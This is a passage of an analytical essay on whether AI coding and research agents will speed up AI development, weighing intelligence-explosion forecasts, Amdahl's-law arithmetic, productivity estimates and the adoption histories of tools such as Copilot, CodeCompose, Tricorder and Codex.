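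An invented example shows why the dates are so close together. Suppose progress runs at twice the old pace, and the pace doubles again after each stretch of progress that would have taken two years at the old pace. The first stretch takes 12 months, the next takes six, and the next takes three. The total never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings there are. No real process can go on like that, so the pattern must eventually break, and the forecast depends on how far AI advances before then.

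The extrapolation holds only if METR's estimate is about right, AI is the main cause, and neither harder-to-find ideas nor scarce computing power slows the loop much over the next year. Tadepalli most directly disputes the last step, from automated AI research to superintelligence. Even a superhuman AI researcher might need data from outside AI research to become superhuman at anything else, and METR's study provides no evidence on whether it would.

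Forecasters who take the argument seriously still disagree widely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, one of the group, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50 percent. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated him in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), puts it at about 20 percent.

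### Mathematics as a rival precedent

Patel offers an outside view of a kind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), where he proposes mathematics as the precedent for AI research. In his account, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition in 2024, and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. He says they moved on to open research problems in 2026, and that by autumn one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

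The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. He thinks the weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a new concept may be worth more to them than a long list of proofs. A lab mainly wants to know whether a method trains a better model, and needn't understand why. Patel adds that persistent researchers could have invented the transformer about two years earlier by combining existing ideas. AI systems are very good at that sort of search.

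Like the software precedent, this is a single case. It also skips the stage that slowed earlier tools down, when organizations had to change how they worked. OpenAI could give a model an open problem and publish the proof without any university changing how it worked first. A lab can do something similar when it gives agents a research problem to work on by themselves, but not when the result has to fit into a training run that hundreds of people are preparing.

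The bigger difference is how hard it is to check the results. A computer can easily check a formal proof, and a correct proof stays correct. To test a new training method, a lab has to train a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Anthropic ran into this problem when it had Claude agents research how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

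Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers a related criticism, that much of AI research consists of working out what to measure. He says good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that improving training data doesn't depend mainly on experts from other fields, citing a study he funded which found that public datasets have improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, both of which machine-learning researchers can do. This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can score AI research, but the scoring can still be expensive. Patel says the study used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, perhaps $100,000.

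Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks with easily checked results, AI can handle jobs about 20 times longer than on METR's usual tasks. So mathematics, where results are also easy to check, probably makes AI look closer to automating research than it is. But the gap might not last long. The Institute says that the length of task AI can handle has been doubling about every four months, and at that rate AI would close a 20-fold gap in less than a year and a half. The cost of the experiments would remain, and better reasoning would reduce it only if AI learned to choose experiments well enough to need fewer.

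### The makers' view of their own technology

People who see AI as a normal technology can reply that every technology looked special to its makers, most of whom were wrong about how quickly everyone else would change. Flyvbjerg's IT managers even wrongly believed that their own projects had no precedents. The makers of AI also have money at stake. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's study, redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, and was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

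These are good reasons to discount what the labs say about themselves, including the Institute's unpublished data and the staff testimony that Ball asks readers to believe. They are weaker reasons to discount Cotra's argument, which anyone who accepts METR's estimate can check. Also, not everyone close to the subject expected a large effect. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

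Used alone, the reply would also dismiss claims that are true. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that if past false alarms were enough to dismiss a new claim, no change could ever be bigger than the ones before it. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow diffusion, because it treats slow adoption as a fact about institutions more than about the technology. That is a large concession for a forecast about AI labs, because labs are institutions too.

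## The view that uptake is fast but the gain to research is small

Some writers accept that AI labs have adopted coding agents very quickly but doubt that this makes AI research much faster. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that models now play a central part in building their successors, but that friction will keep the gains from compounding. The futurist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), partly from OpenAI's internal data. A related essay, *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that whatever still needs human time will limit the pace.

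None of these essays predicts stagnation. Lambert foresaw a year or more of rapid progress, and Naam expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. The gain they expect is small compared with the growth in AI use and too small to set off an intelligence explosion, but it could still be large by the standards of earlier developer tools.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

The rule behind this view is Amdahl's law, which the Anthropic Institute also uses. If a tool speeds up a share s of the work by a factor f, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

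overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/f)

Suppose an engineer spends half of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The coding now takes 2.5 hours and everything else still takes 20, so the week's work takes 22.5 hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If coding had filled 80 percent of the week, the week's work would take 12 hours, a speed-up of about 3.3 times.

Even faster coding would help little. In the first case, a tool that wrote code 80 times as fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to just under 2. Using the tool for more of the work helps much more, so people who agree about how fast AI writes code can still disagree widely about the overall speed-up.

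The possible speed-up depends on the share of time the unautomated work used to take, not its share of tasks. *Musings* warns that when a lab has automated 95 percent of a process, the other 5 percent can limit its speed. If that 5 percent used to take 5 percent of the time, the process can speed up at most 20-fold, which is still a large gain. But if it consists of approvals and arguments that used to take half the time, the process can speed up at most twofold.

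### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Elsewhere on the same page, the baseline is 2021 to 2025.) The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

The eight shouldn't go into the formula as f, because f is the speed of coding per hour and the eight is the increase in the total amount of code. The formula also assumes that each finished piece of work needs a fixed mix of code and other effort. On that assumption, an engineer who spent half the week coding could never merge more than twice as much code, however fast the AI was, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. So an eightfold increase means that engineers now produce much more code for each piece of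 finished work. The extra code may be useful, or much of it may be padding.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the increase implies. Kwa (2026) begins with the same type of formula that Cotra uses for labour and computing power, but with code and all other work as the two inputs:

researcher output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median answer from the people he asked, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. A researcher who produces eight times as much code is then √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

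This result hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers should spend less of their time coding. To still merge eight times as much code, they would have to code about 23 times as fast, which would free a lot of time for the rest of the job. If code is a good substitute, they should spend most of their time on it and would need to code only about five times as fast. Kwa's estimates for these cases are between 2.75 and 2.91. When he also assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the range falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and his central guess is 2.5.

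The value of β matters more, and Kwa keeps it fixed even though he says he is very unsure of it. If coding was only a third of the job, as Narayanan estimates for software work, the first formula gives exactly 2.

### How much of the code is worth having

Kwa's main doubts are about the eightfold increase in code per person. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4, and the estimate for researchers to around 2. Kwa doubts the correction should be much bigger. Code per person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, so wordiness probably explains little of the later rise to eight.

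Researchers may also be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had not thought them worth four years of anyone's time, so counting them as four years saved exaggerates their value.

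Others at METR disagree with Kwa about how much to infer from one number. One colleague suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the true increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's first formula would then give only 1.6. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and infers that the extra code must be valuable, but commenters argued that one could just as well assume that code is a poor substitute for thinking and infer that researchers are wasting time on it. They also argued that much of the new code may go into products such as Claude Code, which could be a good business decision without making research faster.

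Given these objections, the eightfold figure alone can't establish even a doubling. Anthropic could settle some of them by publishing how its researchers now divide their time and how much of its code does nothing.

Kwa converts researchers' productivity into the lab's pace using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which pace depends on labour with an exponent of 0.55 and computing power with an exponent of 0.45. With the same chips, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace. The median answer in Anthropic's staff survey, a fourfold increase in productivity, is harder to reconcile with the statement because it implies progress 2.1 times as fast.

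None of this reassures Kwa. In July he thought AI might double the pace of progress within about a year, and he pointed out that computing power was tripling every year, which speeds up progress whether or not AI helps.

### Lambert's three kinds of friction

Kwa's method treats research as a quantity that rises smoothly with more code. Lambert thinks the work agents can do is too narrow for this to hold. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better score doesn't always mean a more useful model. The best researchers get many ideas to work together without interfering with one another. Lambert says over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. This is an insider's impression, not a measurement, but if it is roughly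 right, agents could do most of the visible work without removing most of the difficulty.

He also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. Directing three or four is a large gain over typing code by hand, and some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to try similar solutions, so later copies add less.

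The remaining obstacle is political. Research leaders decide which projects get the chips, and Lambert doubts that they would let agents spend billions of dollars' worth of computing without people involved. He thinks this limit will last but is not very large.

Lambert offers one precedent from AI research. While he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, there was great excitement about AutoML, software that searches automatically for better model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. AutoML is closer to an AI research assistant than a code-review system is, because it was meant to automate part of the research. But if researchers mostly ignored it, it is an example of slow uptake, and we can infer little from it about a tool that they use all day.

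### Naam's figures from OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using over $7,000, according to Fortune (2026). Patel notes that the heaviest users were at around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer. Uptake was growing very fast, though most researchers were still far behind the heaviest users.

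In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam reports that OpenAI's use of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) rose 124-fold per researcher, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase in experiments, each doubling of token use produced about 7 percent more experiments.

That ratio doesn't measure the gain to research. The supply of chips limits how many experiments a lab can run, whatever its agents do. AI might also help researchers choose better experiments or learn more from each one, which wouldn't raise the number they run. But the extra experiments might be less valuable than the old ones. The Rundown AI reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, which is a more direct sign that people still slow the work.

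Naam accepts that large groups of agents can solve many problems faster, but says adding agents soon stops helping with harder problems in experiments so far. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built the model behind Naam's chart of the loop and found a much smaller gap. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed fixed. For that to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI capability into one scale, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they think the figure has been rising.

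A loop below this threshold can still matter a great deal. If each extra point makes research 9 percent more productive and the gains compound, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive. Naam's argument is therefore much better evidence against an imminent explosion than against a large speed-up.

### Which of the limits are old

Judgment is the most familiar of the limits in these arguments. Compilers and code libraries saved programmers a lot of typing but left them to decide what to build. Narayanan's argument starts from the same point. Review is also an old problem, because any tool that helps people write more code gives their colleagues more to check. The record of developer tools is relevant to both limits, although none of the earlier tools could offer much judgment of its own.

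Diminishing returns have an even longer history. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort. Researchers in those industries kept getting better tools, but the tools didn't reverse the trend. AI shows signs of the same trend. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. A steady pace of AI progress therefore wouldn't prove that the assistants are useless.

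Computing power for experiments limits how much AI research assistants can speed up research, and most earlier developer tools didn't face this limit. An ordinary software team can usually test a change with little computing power and no training run. The history of developer tools therefore can't show how much this limit will hold AI research back. Unlike the differences that optimists cite, this one is a reason to expect smaller gains than software teams got.

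### When the bottleneck moves

The usual reply is that AI may speed up the current bottleneck next. Suppose an engineer's week before AI was 50 percent coding, 30 percent review and debugging, and 20 percent deciding what to do. An eightfold speed-up in coding alone makes the engineer's work 1.8 times as fast overall. If review and debugging later become eight times as fast too, the overall speed-up rises to 3.3 times, and deciding what to do takes up two-thirds of the remaining time.

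Anthropic has begun using an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. People still have to look for the rest, but there are fewer left to find. Anthropic suggests that research taste could also be an ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. This is a guess, but it has some support, because some past claims about what models would never do turned out to be wrong.

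A reader of Lambert's essay on Interconnects asked whether people might eventually turn much of research into tasks that are easy to check, so that many agents could work on them with little friction. That would weaken Lambert's objection to narrow automation, but it would not help with results that only a full-sized training run can confirm.

*Musings* accepts that AI might find ways around human bottlenecks but argues that this takes time. Its example is the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which invented much cheaper ways to make medicines but still needed years of trial, regulation and adjustment. A lab that changes how it reviews internal code doesn't have to wait for a regulator, so the delay should be shorter.

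Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the economics paper, said in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Computing power is the hardest limit to overcome through automation. Agents can waste less of it and pick better experiments, but they can't add chips to a data centre. Even in Anthropic's scenario of AI that designs its own successors, the pace depends on how much computing power is available and how quickly the AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

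## How fast earlier developer tools were taken up

The argument from past rollouts assumes that companies were slow to adopt earlier developer tools. Few companies have published adoption figures with dates, and those figures vary widely. Meta made a coding assistant available to all its programmers in about four weeks, while Google spent years promoting a bug-finding tool that hardly any of its engineers ended up using.

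### Six tools with dated figures

Three of the tools suggest code while a programmer types. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) describes one that Google developed over two years. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's equivalent, CodeCompose. The third, GitHub Copilot, is a commercial product. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses randomised trials of Copilot at several companies, including Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the consulting firm Accenture. DeputyDev, an assistant from the Indian online pharmacy Tata 1mg, reviews pull requests and writes code on request. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) reports a year-long study of 300 of the company's engineers.

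The other two are older kinds of tool, static analysis and Git. Static analysis tools search code for likely bugs without running it. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues) describes the system that shows their warnings to Google's engineers, and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* covers its history up to January 2018. Microsoft moved its Windows engineers to Git, a system for storing code and tracking changes to it, in 2017. The dates of the move come from Microsoft's *The largest Git repo on the planet* (2017).

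| Tool | Start | Uptake at known dates | Optional or imposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis at Google | 2006 | 2014: 35 people ran the early tool FindBugs, while over 18,000 asked for fixes to Tricorder's style warnings. January 2018: most engineers, daily | No mandate, but on by default in Tricorder | Sadowski and colleagues; *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* |
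| Git for Windows engineers | February 2017, with a few hundred people | Over 2,000 by late March; about 3,500 of 4,000 by 24 May | Imposed | Microsoft |
| Google's code completion | Before July 2022 | Over 10,000 programmers by July 2022 | Optional | Tabachnyk and Nikolov |
| Copilot at Microsoft | September 2022 | 8.5% after two weeks; 42.5% by mid-March 2023; 75.6% by January 2024 | Optional | Cui and colleagues |
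| CodeCompose at Meta | Spring 2023 | Available to 100% after four weeks | On by default, but people could turn it off | Murali and colleagues |
| Copilot at Accenture | July 2023 | Over 60% within one to two months; 69.4% by April 2024 | Optional, with training | Cui and colleagues |
| DeputyDev's code writing | March 2025 | About 4% in the first month; 83% by the sixth | Optional | Kumar and colleagues |

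These figures don't all measure the same thing. Cui and colleagues count everyone who has ever used Copilot, including people who tried it once and stopped. Murali and colleagues count the 16,000 programmers who had a CodeCompose suggestion on their screen for at least three-quarters of a second. Meta has tens of thousands of programmers, so some evidently hadn't seen a suggestion even though everyone had access to the tool.

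Most of these tools were in-house. Google, Meta and Tata 1mg built their own, although Tata 1mg's DeputyDev runs on models from Anthropic and other suppliers. Microsoft wrote the software that let Git handle a codebase as large as Windows, though it didn't invent Git itself. Only FindBugs, which two academics created, and Copilot at Accenture came entirely from outside the company using them. A frontier lab that builds its own assistant is therefore doing what most of these companies did.

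### Defaults and reminders

CodeCompose and Copilot did much the same job in the same kind of editor, but the companies introduced them differently. Meta switched CodeCompose on for a quarter of its programmers at a time, first for Python and then for other languages, so one programmer learned that it existed only when it appeared and wrote some code. Fewer than 1 percent of the programmers turned it off.

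In Microsoft's trial, programmers received an email about Copilot and had to sign up. Only 8.5 percent signed up in the first two weeks. Microsoft sent two reminders in February 2023, and the share reached 42.5 percent within two weeks. Copilot required no other changes to how people worked, so the effort of adopting it can't explain the delay. Many people had probably overlooked the first email, though the publicity around ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, may also have made them more receptive.

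Accenture gave about 196 programmers access to Copilot and a training session, and asked managers to encourage their teams to use it. Over 60 percent of this treated group tried Copilot within two months. The control group got access in December 2023, and 24.4 percent had tried it by April. Accenture assigned people to the groups at random, so the treated group was unlikely to have been keener from the start. The training and encouragement probably caused much of the difference, but the trial was small.

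Cui and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40 percent of programmers never tried Copilot, and suspect that personal preference and doubts about its quality put them off. They also warn managers against using early adoption rates to forecast later ones. At Microsoft, adoption rose ninefold in the 16 months after Copilot's first two weeks.

Google's experience with its own AI features was similar. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, report that the most successful ones suggested the next step in a programmer's work, and that experiments with features people had to remember to trigger "have failed to scale". Coding agents have spread quickly at Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic even though someone has to start them and describe a task, so people will apparently tolerate that inconvenience if a tool is useful enough.

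### The long wait for a usable tool

In the slowest case in the table, Google made three attempts to get its engineers to use FindBugs. In 2006 it ran the tool every night and listed the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. It then began filing bug reports by hand. During a week set aside for the work in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings but fixed only 640 of the problems, mostly because the rest weren't worth fixing. Finally, Google had FindBugs post comments during code review. It stopped in 2011 because engineers had lost confidence in the warnings and colleagues with different personal settings saw different ones.

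Tricorder also shows its warnings during code review, so placement alone can't explain its success. It was much stricter about quality. Engineers can click "Not useful" on any warning. When Sadowski and colleagues wrote, a checker went on probation if those clicks made up 10 percent or more of the clicks on its warnings, and the Tricorder team could switch it off if they passed 25 percent. Tricorder usually comments only on lines the programmer has just changed, and it often offers a ready-made fix.

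Reviewers clicked "Please fix" about 700 times a day around 2014 and over 5,000 times a day by January 2018. Google therefore spent most of the delay before 2014 finding a form of static analysis that engineers wanted. There is little sign that engineers resisted a good tool for years.

The Windows move to Git also had a long prehistory. Harry (2017), the Microsoft vice president in charge of the project, writes in *Scaling Git (and some back story)* that Microsoft had decided a couple of years earlier to overhaul its engineering tools, and that it chose Git without ever reaching a consensus. It had already tried to replace the old system with another in-house product. Much of the company adopted that product, but the Windows and Office teams never did. Harry thinks the improvement was too small to justify moving such large teams.

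Git normally copies a project's entire history to each programmer's computer, which was a problem for Windows because its code came to about 300 gigabytes. Microsoft considered splitting the code into many small projects, but after 20 years of development the parts depended on each other too much. It then spent six months on a way to link separate projects together before giving up on that too. About a year before Harry wrote, Microsoft began building the solution that worked, which downloads each file only when someone needs it.

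Once this worked, the rollout was quick. About 2,000 engineers used the old system on a Friday and Git the following Monday. Only 251 of them answered a satisfaction survey two weeks later, and their main complaint was slow commands, since some common operations still took 10 to 15 seconds. But the total number of code changes stayed fairly steady, so people were evidently still getting their work done. The 500 or so engineers who hadn't moved by late May were mostly waiting for a gap between deadlines.

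In both cases, the tool's developers did much of the work that would otherwise have fallen to users. Before Google makes a new check block faulty code from compiling, the tool team finds every existing fault of that type and sends each project a proposed fix, because the check would otherwise break old code across the company. Of the engineers Google surveyed after they received such fixes, 57 percent were happy about them and only 2 percent complained.

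People also adopt a tool more easily when they can do so alone. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 office workers, half of whom received an AI tool for email, documents and meetings. Over six months, the tool mainly affected things that workers could change independently, and had little effect on those that required coordination. These workers weren't programmers, but the finding fits the developer tools. A programmer can accept Copilot's suggestions on their own, but a team that shares code has to agree on where to keep it, which for Windows took an order from management.

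### DeputyDev's first year

Tata 1mg turned on DeputyDev's automatic reviewer for all its code in September 2024. The optional code-writing part followed in March 2025, and the often-quoted usage figure of 4 percent covers only that part's first month. Its use rose in the second and third months and reached 83 percent by the sixth.

Kumar and colleagues then say that use settled at about 60 percent for the rest of the study. That can't be right as written, because the study ended in the sixth month, August 2025. The 83 percent matches the paper's reported growth from 10 users to 250 out of 300, so the 60 percent may be a stricter count of regular users. On either figure, more than half the engineers were using the tool within six months.

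Several problems slowed the tool's adoption at first. Suggestions took two to three seconds to appear, which engineers found too slow, until the tool's developers cut the delay to under half a second. People also needed more training than expected and took time to trust the suggestions. In a July survey, 85 percent of respondents wanted to keep the automatic reviews, but only 62 percent wanted to keep the code suggestions. The developers blamed the lower figure on unstable infrastructure.

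The study's claims about output are much weaker. Its main result is that pull requests took about a third less time to finish in the second six months than in the first, but the automatic reviewer was running in both periods, so this doesn't compare work with and without it. The 30 heaviest users shipped 61 percent more lines of code after the code-writing tool arrived, while the 30 lightest shipped 11 percent less. Kumar and colleagues say they matched the two groups on past productivity, but the heavy users had previously shipped a third less code than the light users. Some engineers may also have used the tool more because they had more code to write that quarter.

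### From most of the staff to most of the work

The AI tools reached staff quickly but took longer to write a large share of the code. CodeCompose was available to all of Meta's programmers within weeks, but it wrote only 8 percent of their code. Google's code completion wrote about 3 percent of new code in July 2022, when over 10,000 programmers were using it. Chandra and Tabachnyk put the share at 50 percent by June 2024, dividing the characters programmers accept from the AI by the total they accept or type.

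A rise from 3 to 50 percent means programmers went from accepting about one character for every 32 they typed to accepting one for every one they typed. The share of suggestions they accepted rose only from 25–34 percent to 37 percent. Greater willingness to accept suggestions therefore explains little of the growth, most of which must have come from longer or more frequent suggestions, more users, or a change in how characters were counted. For example, the 2024 figure leaves out pasted text, and the 2022 one may not.

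Chandra and Tabachnyk attribute the improvement in Google's code completion to larger models, better selection of what to show the model, training on records of which suggestions people accepted, and a better interface. The tool is a partial precedent for the self-improving assistants that Cotra expects, because it improved greatly while people were using it and learned from that use. But it didn't do the research behind its own improvements, which an AI research assistant might do.

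### Failures that nobody writes up

The published record favours successes, partly because a tool's builders often write the reports on it, as they did for CodeCompose, DeputyDev, Tricorder and Google's code completion. When these reports mention failures, they usually do so as background. Sadowski and colleagues spend a few paragraphs on FindBugs and two commercial products, Coverity and Klocwork, all of which largely fell out of use at Google. Chandra and Tabachnyk mention experiments that failed to scale but don't name them. Harry mentions that the team behind Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was backing away from a plan to split its code into packages, but leaves that story for "maybe someday".

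*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 surveys of people who use AI coding assistants. Most of the surveys were short-term, and they mainly covered ChatGPT and Copilot. A tool that a company dropped after a three-month trial would be unlikely to appear in any of them.

Selective publication could make failed rollouts look rare even if most rollouts failed. In a hypothetical case, if companies wrote up half of their successful rollouts but only one in 20 of their failures, six published successes and one published failure would imply about 12 successes and 20 failures.

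The Copilot trials are less exposed to this problem. The companies ran them to decide whether to buy or expand the tool, and Cui and colleagues report the low early uptake. Their appendix also includes a second Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42 percent of the participants. But the companies still chose to share their data, and Copilot was already one of the most successful products of its kind.

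### The forecast from this record

The record gives two very different forecasts, depending on the start date used. Measured from the day a working version reached staff, the successful tools spread fairly quickly. Copilot at Accenture and Git among the Windows engineers both passed the halfway mark in less than two months. DeputyDev took less than six months, and Copilot at Microsoft took between six and 16. CodeCompose was probably among the fastest. Taken at face value, these cases suggest that half of a lab's technical staff would be using a new assistant within a few months, and that it would be surprising if this took much more than a year.

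Adoption of the same tools looks slow when counted from the first serious attempt. Meta spent about a year developing CodeCompose, Google spent two years on its code completion, and Microsoft took at least two years to move Windows to Git. Static analysis at Google took up to eight years to reach a wide audience. Most of that time went into making the tools usable.

The premise that companies took up earlier tools slowly is therefore mostly false when uptake is measured by headcount, at least for tools that worked and caught on. This supports the expectation of fast uptake in the labs, even if AI research assistants are no different from earlier tools. However, six tools are too few for Flyvbjerg's method, and because failed tools are missing, the true range is wider than the published one.

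The record also suggests that different AI research assistants will spread at different speeds. An agent that helps one researcher write training code resembles Copilot, since the researcher can start using it without asking anyone. A system that decides which team's experiments get the chips would be more like moving Windows to Git, because every team would have to switch together and the lab's leaders would probably have to insist. If the lab's researchers don't trust its decisions, it could fail to come into regular use, as FindBugs did.

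## Whether a lab adopts faster because it builds the tool

AI labs build the coding agents they use, while most other companies buy theirs. If building a tool speeds up its adoption, the maker's staff should adopt it sooner than similar people elsewhere with access to the same version. OpenAI has published the most useful figures for checking this, because they cover both its own employees and its customers.

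### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

OpenAI released a first, limited version of Codex in April 2025. About 40 percent of its employees used it by August 2025 and nearly 98 percent by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*. Customers were far behind. Among people who had used Codex or ChatGPT in the previous 28 days, only 17.3 percent of those with business accounts and fewer than 1 percent of those with personal accounts had used Codex, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports that the business share had been close to zero in August 2025, so it was rising quickly too.

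The gap is also wide among engineers. By March 2026, Codex produced more than 90 percent of the AI output of OpenAI's average engineer, measured in tokens. For the average engineer at a business customer, the latest figure was 26.8 percent. That average is low mainly because many of these engineers don't use Codex at all, so the main delay outside OpenAI is in getting people to start. Those who do use Codex use it so heavily that it accounts for 88.3 percent of all the tokens that the customers' engineers generate.

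The paper's six authors are all OpenAI employees or contractors, and nobody else has checked the numbers. The paper also counts only OpenAI's products, which is a bigger problem for the comparison. An engineer at a bank who codes with Claude Code all day and occasionally asks ChatGPT a question counts as someone who hasn't adopted Codex, despite already relying on a coding agent. OpenAI's own staff have much less reason to use a rival's agent, so the figures exaggerate how far other companies lag behind OpenAI in using agents of any kind.

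Johnston and colleagues say that usage inside OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked much like usage at its business customers in June 2026. Even taken at face value, this comparison puts the customers only about six to twelve months behind.

OpenAI did not adopt Codex especially fast at first. Copilot passed 50 percent adoption at Accenture within two months, and DeputyDev did at Tata 1mg within six. Codex was at 40 percent after four months, but that figure covers all OpenAI employees, including lawyers and recruiters, so adoption among engineers may have been much higher. Even so, the average OpenAI worker generated less than 10 percent of their tokens with Codex through August 2025, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), and the average engineer didn't move most of their AI use to it until December. Like Google's engineers with static analysis, OpenAI's staff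 seem to have waited for a version that was good enough.

OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters are a useful case because they work for the company that makes Codex but don't help build it. They hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April it produced about 20 percent of their AI output, and within another month about 75 percent. At OpenAI's business customers, Codex still produced 1.9 percent of the AI output of the average person in a legal job in June.

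Johnston and colleagues mention that OpenAI pushed its staff to use Codex during these months, with training sessions and regular feedback, but they don't try to separate the effect of this push from that of improvements to Codex. The Next Web wrongly complains that the paper doesn't address whether OpenAI encouraged its staff to use the tool. The paper also lists further advantages: OpenAI puts no limit on how much AI its employees use, managers are keen, and the staff know the models well and share tips. A company that buys its agents rather than building them could copy most of this if it were willing to pay.

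OpenAI's staff also organise their work around Codex more than its customers do. In one week of June 2026, 10.7 percent of staff never ran two agents at once, compared with 67.4 percent of business users. "Skills", which are saved instructions for recurring tasks, were used by 96.2 percent of staff and 30.4 percent of business users. These habits are closer to absorption than to uptake, although running several agents at once doesn't prove that staff get more done.

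### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic and Google publish how much of their code comes from AI, which measures uptake by share of work instead of by the number of people using the tools. Anthropic could attribute over 80 percent of the lines merged into its production code to Claude in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. The true share may be higher, since Anthropic's attribution system has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 percent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

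On a call on 29 October 2024 (McKenna, 2024), Google told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted (Google, 2024). *Cloud Next '26* (Google, 2026) gives figures of 50 percent for autumn 2025 and 75 percent for April 2026. The share therefore rose from more than a quarter to three quarters in just under 18 months.

Google doesn't explain how it calculates these shares, and different methods can give very different results. Its engineers put the AI share at 50 percent of characters in June 2024. Four months later the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a figure about half as large. AI use is unlikely to have halved in that time, so the two figures are probably based on different definitions. Pichai's figure took about a year to reach the engineers' 50 percent.

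### Fitting an S-curve

A new technology often spreads along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share at time t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

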